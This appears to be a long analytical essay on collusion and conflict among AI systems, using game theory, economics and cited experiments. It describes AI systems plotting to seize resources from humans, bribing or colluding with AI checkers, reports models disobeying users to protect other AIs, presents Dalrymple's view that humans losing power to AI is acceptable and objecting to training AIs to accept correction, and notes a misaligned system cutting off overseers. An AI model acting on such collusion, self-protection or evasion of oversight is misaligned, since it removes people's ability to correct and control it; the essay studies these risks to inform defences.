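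Collusion is easier between systems that interact repeatedly, because each can punish the other's betrayal later. Suppose two systems each gain 3 every time both keep a secret. A system that betrays the other gains 5 that time, but only 1 each time afterwards. In a single encounter, betrayal yields 5 and keeping the secret yields 3. Over ten encounters, betrayal in the first yields 5 + 9 = 14, while keeping the secret throughout yields 30.

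Drexler's conditions suit systems that answer questions, because a designer can start them fresh for each problem. A defender and a provider that work side by side for years are close to the opposite case. They are only two systems, they deal with each other constantly, each has to observe what the other does, and both need memory.

Some of the practices also have bigger drawbacks than Drexler suggests. Competing proposals and critics improve the answers, so developers have a reason to use them anyway. But long memories and open communication make AI agents more useful, so a developer who is not worried about collusion has little reason to give them up.

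### Children governing a city of sociopaths

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this kind of proposal in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a few children governing a city of sociopaths, who start out divided into warring factions. The children use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who informs on a plot. This works only until the sociopaths can take the chest for themselves.

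Suppose people use misaligned AI systems to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger of collusion would be greatest shortly before this work succeeded. The misaligned systems would have the most reason to look for partners then, because they would never have another chance to take control afterward.

They also doubt that AI monitors would solve the problem. A monitor has to be capable enough to recognize the other system's tricks, but not so capable that it might betray people itself. Limiting communication to narrow channels may not be enough either, since AI systems trained separately can already send each other secret messages. People who catch a system cheating also have to know how to fix it.

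Two AI systems with conflicting aims can still gain by colluding. Suppose both want the same resource, which is worth 100 to either of them, and each receives a reward worth 1 for doing its work. If they collude to take the resource and split it evenly, each gets 50. Only systems with almost exactly opposite aims would have nothing to gain from colluding. A designer can reward a critic for every fault it finds in a proposer's work, but this sets them against each other only within that task.

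Very capable systems may also find ways to cooperate that their designers did not think of. This is a good reason for caution, but it does not prove that such a way always exists. Whether the systems can cooperate depends largely on how easily they can reach and enforce an agreement.

In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Ruthenis argues that ease of communication would be enough for AGIs (AIs with general abilities) to collude against humans, even if their goals conflict. In his example, two hostile colonial powers want a tribe's land, and the tribe tries to play them off against each other. One power takes the tribe's offer seriously. But the powers meet each other much more often than either meets the tribe, and they have many other things to trade. They work out what the tribe is doing, and the rival makes the first power a better offer. The two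 then divide the land while still hating each other.

He thinks superintelligent systems would have further advantages. Good reasoners may come to reason alike, which would let each predict the others without communicating. People could not take part in such a deal because they could not predict the systems, and the systems could not predict them well enough.

A commenter on the essay expects competing coalitions instead. AI systems that partly share human aims would side with people, and the rest would form an alliance of convenience, as the Axis powers did in the Second World War. Ruthenis assumes that none of the systems cares about people. If even one does, a plot that needs every system's cooperation will fail. But if all the developers make the same alignment mistake, people may have no such ally.

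### When reporting a plot pays

Whether collusion is worthwhile depends heavily on the details, as a small model illustrates. In the model, *n* AI systems can plot to seize something worth 100 and share it equally. The plot needs all of them, succeeds half the time, and leaves them with nothing if it fails. A loyal system earns 1, and one that reports the plot earns 4 more, for a total of 5. Joining the plot has an expected value of 0.5 × 100/*n*, or 50/*n*.

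| Number of systems | Value of joining | Value of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 5 |

A system gains more by colluding than by reporting collusion when there are five systems, but gains more by reporting when there are twenty. This supports Drexler's advice to use many systems. It counts against an arrangement with one defender and one provider, where joining in collusion is worth five times as much as reporting it.

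The result also depends on people still being able to pay the reward. If an informer expects to receive the extra 4 with probability *q*, reporting is worth 1 + 4*q*. With twenty systems, reporting is worth more than joining only if *q* is above 0.375. When the plotters are strong enough to take the treasure chest, *q* may be close to zero.

Binding agreements would change the result too. With twenty systems, each would get 2.5 if all of them joined the plot and 1 if all of them stayed loyal, so they would all prefer the plot. It fails only because each can do better still by reporting the others. If they could bind themselves not to report, each would gain more by plotting than by staying loyal, as long as there were fewer than fifty systems.

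The prize must not be too large either. With twenty systems, joining is worth more than reporting once the prize exceeds 200. If the prize were control of the world's resources, worth perhaps 100,000 on this scale, joining would be worth 2,500. People who controlled those resources could give the first informer that much, but they would be promising 2.5% of them to a system they do not trust, and the system might not believe the promise.

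Penalties can help when rewards are too small. If failed plotters each lose *L*, joining a five-system plot is worth 10 − 0.5*L*, so any penalty above 10 makes reporting the better choice. The penalty has to be something the system cares about. Shutdown, for example, deters a system only if it would rather keep running.

The model assumes that each system decides independently whether to expose a plot. If each would do so with probability 0.1, whatever it stood to gain, a plot among five systems stays secret 59% of the time, and one among twenty only 12% of the time. But twenty copies of the same AI model might all decide alike, and their plot would then stay secret 90% of the time.

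### Trade or merge

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, has long argued that AI systems may be able to make binding agreements much more easily than people can. In a 2008 mailing list message, *trade or merge?*, he compared them to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and work without information that the other side withholds. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but find it harder to make managers and employees serve the owners. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive to AI systems, which could build a third AI to pursue their combined aims.

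His later post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* describes this as combining utility functions, which score how good each outcome is for a system. If systems A and B agree on weights of 0.6 and 0.4, an outcome that A scores at 80 and B at 60 gets a combined score of 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 60 = 72. An outcome that gives A everything, which A scores at 100 and B at 0, gets 60. The merged system chooses the compromise, and neither A nor B has to trust the other afterwards.

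Each system would still have to make sure that the new AI had the agreed aims. Ruthenis acknowledges that each might try to sabotage the joint project in its own favour, but expects superintelligent systems to overcome this problem, as countries sometimes keep treaties. He assumes they will have solved the alignment problem for themselves and can write down their own aims exactly. People would not be able to check the new AI's design, so they could not safely join the agreement.

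No AI system can do this today. A current model's aims, so far as it has any, are spread across billions of numbers that nobody can read as a utility function. The model would also need a way to verify that another system was actually running the code it had shown.

If these abilities develop gradually, there may be a period in which AI systems are good enough to help with safety research but still bad at making secret agreements. Drexler's methods would be most useful then. People could use this period to strengthen their defences, but nobody knows how long it would last.

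Dai also concludes that a system people can shut down or modify is a poor partner for one they cannot, because people could change its aims after the merger. This makes correctable systems less likely to join a plot. But if cooperating with other AIs brings large advantages, correctable systems will also miss out on those, and developers will be tempted to make their systems harder to correct.

### Would AI systems keep human law?

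The economist Robin Hanson thinks people could live safely among much more capable AI systems, whatever the systems valued, if the systems settled their own disputes under the same law that protected people. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares people in this position to retirees choosing a country to live in, who have few skills to offer and so mainly need the locals to respect their property. Under a shared law, people could likewise live comfortably on their savings.

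In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson explains why the systems would not take people's property. He compares them to working people today, who could rob retirees but would have to organize to do it. Organizing one robbery would make it easier to organize another against someone else, so each robber would have to worry about being the next victim.

Katja Grace develops this argument in *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* She points out that anyone who wants to overturn the law has to recruit a majority without alerting people who will call for punishment. Those who hear about the plan have a reason to report it, because they risk punishment if they keep quiet. Grace thinks neither this risk nor the fear of being the next target depends on human kindness, so both could also restrain AI systems.

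The fear of being robbed next deters the systems only if they see a robbery of humans as a precedent. Suppose each system owns property worth 200 and would gain 5 from robbing people. If the robbery raised a system's chance of later losing everything by more than 2.5 percentage points, its expected loss would exceed the gain. If the systems regarded humans as a special case, and the chance rose by only half a point, the expected loss would be 1 and the robbery would be profitable.

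Grace therefore warns against any clear line between humans and AI systems. If the boundary is obvious, potential robbers know who will be on their side and can be confident that the robbery can stop there. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson similarly recommends that people and AI systems live intermingled and use the same or similar institutions to keep the peace. Plans for divided authority often instead give AI systems their own rules and offices. In AgentCity, for example, agents vote on one set of rules while humans write and judge the others. This keeps the agents away from the highest powers, but it also draws the kind of line that worries Grace.

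Dai replies that systems able to merge would not need law to keep the peace among themselves, so preserving human institutions might achieve little. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* that even if AI systems needed property rights, they could grant them only to each other. An AI that took from humans might not lose the trust of other AIs, just as a farmer who takes eggs from a hen does not get a reputation as a thief. AI systems might also be able to inspect each other's minds, so they would not have to judge each other's honesty by their treatment of humans.

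Hanson's argument is most convincing while people and AI systems are closely connected and each AI system is unsure who would be the next victim. It weakens if the systems can reliably promise to stop at humans. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that until fairly recently, people did not respect even the property of other human cultures, which suggests powerful groups can keep a law among themselves while robbing outsiders.

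### Paying a supervisor to refuse bribes

Economists have studied how to prevent collusion between a supervisor and the person being supervised. The standard starting point is Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), which argues that coalitions within an organization can greatly reduce both supervision and communication. To prevent them, the owner has to pay the supervisor enough to refuse a bribe.

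Suppose an AI provider gains 60 by hiding a safety fault, and the AI checker finds it. The provider would offer the checker up to 60 to stay silent, perhaps as computing power or a promise of future help. People therefore have to offer the checker at least 60 to report the fault. If the checker finds such a fault in one period out of ten, the rewards average at least 6 per period.

People can reduce the reward needed to counter a bribe by making bribes harder to deliver. If the two systems lose half of a bribe's value in hiding it, the 60 that the provider spends is worth only 30 to the checker, and a reward of 30 is enough. Monitoring transfers of computing power and money between the systems would therefore help even if it did not catch every bribe.

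*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that splitting supervisory tasks and information among several self-interested regulators can make it harder for a company to capture them. Each regulator then has less discretion to abuse.

As a simplified example, suppose a company has two faults. Hiding both is worth 60 to it, and hiding only one is worth 20. A regulator who knows about both can demand up to 60 for silence, so the reward for refusing the company's money has to be at least 60.

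Now suppose two regulators each discover one fault and do not know what the other will do. If the other fault becomes public, hiding this one is worth 20 to the company. If the other stays hidden, hiding this one is worth 40, the difference between 60 and 20. A regulator who wants to be sure the company will accept can demand at most 20. A reward of 20 for each regulator is therefore enough, which makes the total 40 instead of 60.

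The saving disappears if the regulators are willing to gamble. A regulator could demand 40 and hope that the other fault stays hidden. If the chance of this is above one half, the gamble is worth more than the reward of 20. Laffont and Martimort likewise note that their result depends on regulators making safe offers, which the company will accept whatever its private circumstances. It also helps if the regulators cannot share what they know, because two AI checkers that can talk freely might act like a single regulator who knows about both faults.

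Large rewards for reporting give a supervisor a reason to threaten an innocent party with a false report. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2006) model both bribery and extortion, and the best design they find sometimes tolerates bribery but never extortion, because a bribe at least costs the guilty party something, whereas extortion punishes good behaviour. They recommend using evidence that nobody can manipulate. For AI systems, this could mean mathematical proofs or tamper-proof activity logs.

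### Collusion in simulated markets

Today's AI models can also coordinate without a bribe or agreement. Companies can likewise learn to compete less by responding only to each other's behavior in the market, which economists call tacit collusion.

*Institutional AI* describes and extends an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024) in which language models ran two companies that each made the same two products. In every round, each company chose how much of each product to make. The price of a product was 100 minus half the total quantity. One company could make the first product for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other company had the reverse costs. The models could not talk to each other, but they saw past quantities, prices and profits, and they kept notes. They played for 50 rounds without knowing when the game would end.

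In all ten runs with these costs, the companies divided the market, and each dominated the product it could make more cheaply. Typically, one company made about 80 units and the other made 5. If each company had chosen its best response to the other's output, they would have made about 47 and 27 units.

Dividing the market may not have hurt customers. The companies did not restrict output, and at 85 units the price is 57.5, compared with about 63.3 under ordinary competition between two companies, where each produces its best-response quantity. Each company also has lower costs for one product, which gives it a reason to specialize even without collusion. The result shows that models can settle into separate territories without talking, but not that they found the most profitable way to exploit customers.

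*Institutional AI*, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, used the same kind of market to test whether rules could prevent this. It compared no rules, a written ban on collusion in the models' instructions, and public rules enforced by software. The software checked for signs of collusion such as specialization and high market shares. It began with a warning, then imposed fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and could suspend a company from the market. Companies that changed their behaviour could earn credits to reduce their penalties.

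In the experiment, three models played against themselves and each other, with 90 runs under each set of rules. A five-level scale measured how far companies divided the market. A run counted as severe if, for example, one product made up more than about 84% of a company's output, compared with about 64% under ordinary competition.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average level, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
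| Runs at the severe level | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The written ban made little difference. With GPT-5 Mini running both companies, the average level rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Using different models did not help either. With no rules, pairs of different models averaged 3.22 and pairs of the same model averaged 2.98. Buying a checker from another company may therefore do little to prevent collusion, just as it does little to prevent shared mistakes.

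Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues rely on the same kind of deterrence as AgentCity, in which the expected penalty has to outweigh the gain. Even so, the software imposed 427 fines on the companies, an average of almost five per run, and 81 of the 90 runs included at least one warning or penalty.

The comparison is biased in favor of the enforced rules, because the software penalized specialization and high market shares, and the experiment then measured collusion by the same two things. It did not test whether companies would find a form of collusion that the software could not detect. The companies also had no way to bribe the enforcer, which was an ordinary program with fixed thresholds. The experiment therefore supports putting an incorruptible enforcer over AI systems, but it does not support relying on one AI system to police another.

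Models may also protect each other without being offered anything in return. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, found that all eight leading models it studied sometimes disobeyed their users' instructions in order to protect another AI system. A checker with this tendency might not report a plot even when reporting it would bring a larger reward.

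### Dalrymple's coalition of good systems

Cooperation between AI systems could also be a defence. Dalrymple called for a night-watchman singleton in 2022, but by 2026 he was hoping for a coalition of well-aligned systems that would be stronger than any rogue system. In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he estimated the risk of AI catastrophe at below 5%, partly because he thinks recent models have become wiser.

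Dalrymple expects good systems to find cooperation easier than bad ones do, because good systems have similar aims while each rogue system wants something different. Formal proofs could let members of a coalition of good systems verify each other's claims. Ruthenis and Dai worry about nearly the same abilities, but Dalrymple expects most of the systems that use them to be good.

Dalrymple gives the example of 20 systems that each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of turning against the group on any given day. He says a majority would never do so together. If the failures are independent, the daily chance that at least 11 systems fail is about 2 in 10^28. But if just 1% of each system's failures came from a cause that affects all 20, the whole group would fail on about one day in 100,000, or once every 270 years. Collusion would raise the risk further, because a system that turns would try to recruit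 others.

He suggests that the council leading the coalition should have between 5 and 31 centres of power. A council with too few would resemble a dictatorship, and one with too many could not agree on changes to its rules. He bases the range on an old analysis whose details he has forgotten, and now presents it as his opinion. If a council is small enough to agree easily, its members may also be able to plot together. In the model above, a system gains by joining a plot whenever there are fewer than ten systems.

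Dalrymple wants the council to include models from several developers, so that one company's bad training decision could not corrupt a majority. He expects about five models to remain competitive. If 31 seats were divided almost equally among them, three of the five would have to go wrong to produce a bad majority. He thinks different instructions would probably provide enough variety even without different models, but Nogueira and colleagues' findings on shared faults give little support for that view.

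He admits he does not know how the coalition would start. He imagines a network of AI agents that trade honestly, earn money for the companies that pay for them, and spend some of their time on public goods such as secure operating systems. Honest members might be at a disadvantage at first, and he thinks the coalition needs perhaps a year or two before it can defend against people who misuse openly available models.

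The coalition would also not keep people in charge. Dalrymple considers it inevitable that humans will gradually lose power to AI, and does not think this is necessarily bad. He also objects to training AI systems to accept correction without having a say. If the coalition's members turned out to be less wise than he believes, people would face a group of systems that cooperate well and nobody had trained to accept correction.

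## Conflict between the systems

AI systems that fail to cooperate may fight. One might cut another's power supply, corrupt its data or destroy equipment that both could have used. But very capable systems should be good at finding deals, and a deal that produced the same outcome without the damage would leave both better off.

Political scientists face the same puzzle about states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why governments that take all of a war's losses into account would still fight. He sets aside wars that leaders start out of bias or because their citizens bear the losses.

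### The range of possible deals

Suppose systems A and B both want a block of computing power worth 1 in total. If they fight, A takes all of it with probability 0.6, and each side loses 0.1 in the fight, whoever wins. A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a fight, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore better for both than fighting.

In general, if A wins with probability *p* and fighting costs the two sides *a* and *b*, the range runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*. Its width is the total cost of fighting. Fearon shows that such a range exists whenever fighting is costly, the parties can divide the prize finely, and neither would rather gamble than take a sure share of the same average value. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides missed a deal that both would have preferred, not only that each expected to gain from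 fighting.

This calculation includes only the damage that the systems care about. If most of the damage falls on people and the systems ignore it, the figure for each system might be 0.01 instead of 0.1. The range then shrinks to between 0.59 and 0.61, and the systems can miss it through a small misjudgment.

### Three ways to miss a deal

Two systems may fail to reach a deal because each has private information. Suppose each believes it would win a conflict with probability 0.75 and would lose 0.1 of the disputed value by fighting. Each then demands at least 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65 of that value. These demands add up to 1.3, which is more than there is to divide, so no deal is possible. Fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so each side must know something the other does not, such as a hidden weakness in its opponent's software. Revealing the weakness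 would correct the opponent's estimate but also let the opponent repair it.

Uncertainty about losses from fighting can have the same effect. Suppose A knows it would win with probability 0.6, but not whether B's losses from fighting would be 0.05 or 0.3, which are equally likely. If A demands 0.65, B accepts in either case. If A demands 0.9, B accepts only if its losses would be 0.3, and otherwise fights. A then gets 0.9 half the time and 0.5 from war the other half, an average of 0.7, so the larger demand is better for A even though it leads to war half the time.

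B could announce that it would lose little by fighting, but it would say the same if it stood to lose a lot, so A has no reason to believe it. Fearon proves that, in a similar game, talk alone does not change the risk of war. To be believed, B has to do something a weaker party would not dare to, such as preparing to attack, and this may itself start the war.

The parties may also be unable to commit to a deal. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff, neither can trust the other not to. Repeated dealings make collusion easier, but they do not help here, because a party destroyed by a betrayal cannot punish it.

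Finally, some goods may be impossible to divide. Fearon finds this explanation the least convincing, because states can usually offer money, link one dispute to another, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war. AI systems can divide computing power finely, but not the final decision on whether a third superintelligence may exist. They could still draw lots for that decision if they could rely on the loser to accept the result.

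### A defender watching a provider grow

A defensive system whose lead over a provisioning system is shrinking may have a reason to attack while it still can. Fearon's model of preventive war shows when this happens.

Suppose the two systems divide a resource worth 1 every year, and value each year's share at *δ* times that of the year before. The provider would win a fight with probability *p*₁ this year and *p*₂ in every later year. A fight would settle the division permanently, at a one-time cost of *c* to the defender. The defender does better by attacking now if

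*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)².

For example, let *δ* be 0.9, which makes the whole stream of resources worth 10 today. Let *c* be 1, and let the provider's chance of winning rise from 0.2 to 0.5. The left side is then 0.25 and the right side 0.01, so the defender attacks. Fighting now gives it an expected 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. If it waits, the provider can push the defender's future share down to what a fight next year would bring, which is 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, or 3.6 in today's terms. Even if the provider gave up everything this year, waiting would be worth only 1 + 3.6 = 4.6 to the defender.

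The provider would promise better terms for later years, but it will have no reason to keep that promise once it is stronger. The defender need not expect the provider to attack. Fearon points out that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later. A defensive system might similarly fear having to permit research later that it can forbid today. A narrow mandate does not remove this motive, because a defensive system's job includes preserving its ability to keep the peace.

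The result changes if the provider's chance of winning rises from 0.2 to 0.5 more slowly, in ten yearly steps of 0.03. The left side is then 0.007 in the first year and smaller after that, so the provider can prevent an attack by leaving the defender 97% of the resource in the first year and less in each later year. States rarely make the whole gain in one year, but AI systems might, which makes preventive war a greater danger for them.

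A third party that could enforce the deal would solve the problem. Without one, the provider can make itself less threatening by giving away some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European states which gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains. A provider could transfer part of each new data centre to the defender, or share the methods behind its latest improvements.

Transferring computing power to settle one dispute can create a new problem, because it strengthens the recipient in the next dispute. In 1939, for example, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. According to Fearon, this problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer would greatly change the odds of winning. AI systems can transfer computing power in small amounts, but they can't divide a password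 that lets one system control the other.

### Inspection, commitment and speed

AI systems may be able to avoid war in ways that states cannot. If they could read each other's code, they would have less private information. They might also be able to make promises they cannot break. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* suggests that an AI could delegate a negotiation to a second system that follows instructions the other side can audit. The agenda comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AIs. Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda on cooperation, conflict and transformative AI covers the subject more broadly.

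Inspection and commitment together can sustain cooperation, as a simple program for the prisoner's dilemma shows. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and betrays otherwise. The two copies will cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program.

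The same abilities can also make conflict more likely. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that an aggressive commitment is more credible, and therefore more attractive, if others can verify it. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences and ignore whether someone's past bad behaviour created their options. Such an agent gives in to a threat whenever it expects resisting to be worse. These agents may therefore race to commit first, which can be disastrous if they commit too early.

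In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Suppose the resource is worth 1, each side has an even chance of winning all of it in a fight, and fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.2. If neither locks in a demand, they split the resource and get 0.5 each. If only one does, it gets 0.6 and the other accepts 0.4. If both do, they fight, and each gets 0.3 on average.

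| | B waits | B locks in 60% |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 0.5, B 0.5 | A 0.4, B 0.6 |
| A locks in 60% | A 0.6, B 0.4 | A 0.3, B 0.3 |

If A locks in its demand, it gains 0.1 if B has waited and loses 0.1 if B has not. A therefore does better by locking in if it thinks the chance that B has already done so is below one half. If both systems put this chance at 40%, both lock in their demands, and each expects 0.3 instead of 0.5. They could instead make revocable commitments and withdraw them if the demands clash. But if a system withdraws whenever it meets a tough demand, the other system has a reason to make one.

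The essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that a system could resist this kind of pressure by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument, but still thinks the proposed solution might keep a small overlap between the two sides' demands from turning into a disaster.

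Reading code does not guarantee agreement either. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants have to agree on one of three times for a meeting. The first time is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second has the reverse values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different times, both principals get 0. One principal may submit a program that always insists on its preferred time, expecting the other's program to read this and give way. If both principals do this, they get nothing, even though each program can read the other perfectly, because neither principal knew in advance which program the other would submit.

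AI may also not add much to the ability to make commitments. A commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* thinks that governments could already make very strong commitments with current technology, but don't because they don't know what they want to commit to.

Whether AI makes war rarer may depend on whether systems can verify each other's commitments before they can make irrevocable ones. If they can, they can find out that their demands clash while there is still time to change them. If irrevocable commitments come first, each system has a reason to commit quickly. Faster communication shortens the dangerous delay between making a commitment and verifying it, but faster action leaves people less time to step in.

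### Fighting without the damage

Systems that cannot agree on how to divide something may still agree on a less destructive way to settle the dispute. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the term safe Pareto improvement for a change in how agents play or bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would otherwise have acted. Because such a change leaves no party worse off, the parties can accept it without agreeing on what is fair.

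For example, A and B could hold a lottery that gives A the same chance of winning it would have had in a war. In the earlier example, A would win a war with probability 0.6 and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting. War is therefore worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, while the lottery is worth 0.6 and 0.4. Each side gains the 0.1 it would have lost by fighting. If they disagree about the odds, they could simulate the war instead, though an accurate simulation would need information that each side has reasons to hide.

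The loser also has to accept the result. If A loses the lottery, it gets nothing, while a real war would still be worth 0.5 to it. A lottery therefore works only if A can bind itself in advance, and systems that could not commit to an ordinary deal may not be able to commit to this one. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies improvements based on promises whose violation others can detect afterwards, including promises to disarm. Detection helps most when the injured side can still respond.

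A surrogate goal instead redirects threats to something harmless. Suppose a competitor threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob's AI agent gives up a market. Bob can instruct the agent to care as much about the competitor burning $100 as about the advertisements. The competitor can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting its way. If the agent refuses and the competitor carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year.

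In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can adopt a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios with two versions of each threat, one to harm the user and one to burn an equal amount of money. They wanted the model to give in to both equally often. They compared a simple instruction, additional training, and a three-step method in which the model identifies a money-burning threat, translates it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and responds to that in a fresh conversation.

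Training and the three-step method came much closer to the aim than the simple instruction did. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. When money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the model's choices by at most about 1–5 percentage points, depending on the model. The simple instruction changed them by more than 10 points when the model could not reason before answering.

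The experiment used models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, and it tested only the target of the threats. It did not show that a threatening system would switch to the harmless threat, which it will do only if it trusts that the target cares about that threat. The models also needed special instructions to resist pointless threats. Without these instructions, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to serious ones.

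In the meeting example, each principal can add a fallback clause to its program. If both programs contain the clause and would otherwise choose different times, both choose the third time. Each principal then gets 1 instead of 0 without lowering its original demand. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the principals' beliefs, each will be willing to use such a clause. The clause guarantees each principal at least the payoff from its least favourable efficient outcome, which is 1 here. They could do better by alternating between the first and second times, which would give each an average of 2.

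Less destructive conflict may also encourage tougher bargaining. With the lottery as a fallback, A will not accept less than 0.6 and B will not accept less than 0.4, so the 0.2-wide range of possible deals disappears. This does no harm if both honour the lottery, but if one backs out after making a tougher demand, they may end up in a real war they would otherwise have avoided. DiGiovanni therefore considers requiring a system to demand the same amount whether or not its counterpart takes part in the arrangement. It is still unclear what the exact rule should be and how a counterpart could verify it.

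DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but thinks early mistakes could prevent this. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war might then leave nobody to approve a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any human. This exception could be dangerous, because a misaligned system might cut off contact with its overseers and then describe any change it wanted as a surrogate goal.

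### The power to shut each other down

Some designs for rival systems let each system shut down the others if they go wrong. This lets them check each other, but it may also give each one an incentive to shut down the others first.

Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.6 if both attack at once, 0.75 if A attacks first and 0.45 if B does. As before, each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A will not accept a share smaller than 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65, because it could expect that much from attacking first. B could expect 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45 from attacking first, so it will not let A have more than 0.55. No division satisfies both whenever the advantage of attacking first, here 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30, is greater than the two sides' combined loss from fighting, here 0.20.

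Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages between states have often been this large. Even in July 1914, when European leaders greatly overrated the value of attacking first, doing so also had political disadvantages. He thinks such advantages usually contribute to war by narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept. Shutdown powers could come closer to the extreme case, because a successful shutdown leaves the attacker undamaged and the victim unable to respond.

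False alarms make this worse. Suppose that on any given day there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that A is about to shut B down. B's monitors always detect a real attack, but they also raise a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Ten out of eleven alarms are then false. Suppose B's loss would be 100 if it ignored a real attack and 5 if it wrongly shut A down. After an alarm, the expected loss is 100/11, or about 9.1, from waiting and 50/11, or about 4.5, from shutting A down. B therefore acts on the alarm even though it is probably false. If both systems follow this policy and their false alarms are independent, the chance that a false alarm triggers at least one shutdown in ten years is about 52%.

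A also knows that B might shut it down by mistake, which gives A another reason to act first. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Fearon notes that the political scientist Robert Powell disputes that such fear can build up between rational adversaries. Even if Powell is right, a single false alarm is enough to start a fight.

Protected backups would reduce the danger. If B can restart from a copy that A cannot reach, its loss from ignoring a real attack might be only 20. Waiting then has an expected loss of about 1.8, and B no longer acts on the alarm. Making shutdowns easy to reverse has a more mixed effect. If the loss from a mistaken shutdown is only 1, B will act on alarms again, because acting now has an expected loss of about 0.9. B would make more mistakes, but each would do less harm. Developers could also require two of three systems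 to agree before shutting down the third, but this would let two colluding systems remove an honest one.

The paired American and Chinese night watchmen, which might clash over an invasion of Taiwan, would face several of these dangers at once. Each government would be reluctant to let the other inspect its watchman, because learning how it works may also reveal how to disable it. Both watchmen are supposed to keep improving, so the one that improves more slowly might consider a preventive attack. If the watchmen act quickly, the governments may have no time to check whether an apparent invasion fleet is only on an exercise. The two sides would also find it hard to compromise over intervention in Taiwan, since the American watchman either stops the invasion or allows it.

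The governments could reduce these risks by settling what happens in Taiwan before they start the watchmen. They could also keep the two systems improving at the same pace, and keep protected copies of both. For disputes they did not foresee, they would need an arbiter that both accept.

Hiroshi Yamakawa's *Peacekeeping Conditions for an Artificial Intelligence Society* (2019) considers a larger group of AI agents that together keep the peace among humans. Yamakawa spreads the work over many agents to make it fast and robust. Each agent adapts to its own surroundings, so conflicts arise even when they share the same overall goals. He argues they can stay at peace if every agent believes all the others are pursuing goals acceptable to the whole society. Limited communication, difficulty in understanding one another's goals, and the amount of computation needed could prevent this, so he proposes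 a system for managing the agents' goals.

The paired watchmen do not meet Yamakawa's condition. One government accepts stopping an invasion of Taiwan as a goal and the other does not, and perfect communication would only make the disagreement clearer. A goal-management system also needs someone to decide which goals are acceptable. The condition fits better inside a single watchman made of several specialized systems, because those systems share an overall purpose from the start.

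### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in simulated international crises. The 21 two-player games included one for each model against a copy of itself. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war, and neither player could see the other's current move before choosing.

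All the games included nuclear threats or posturing by at least one side. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each of three higher levels.

| | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
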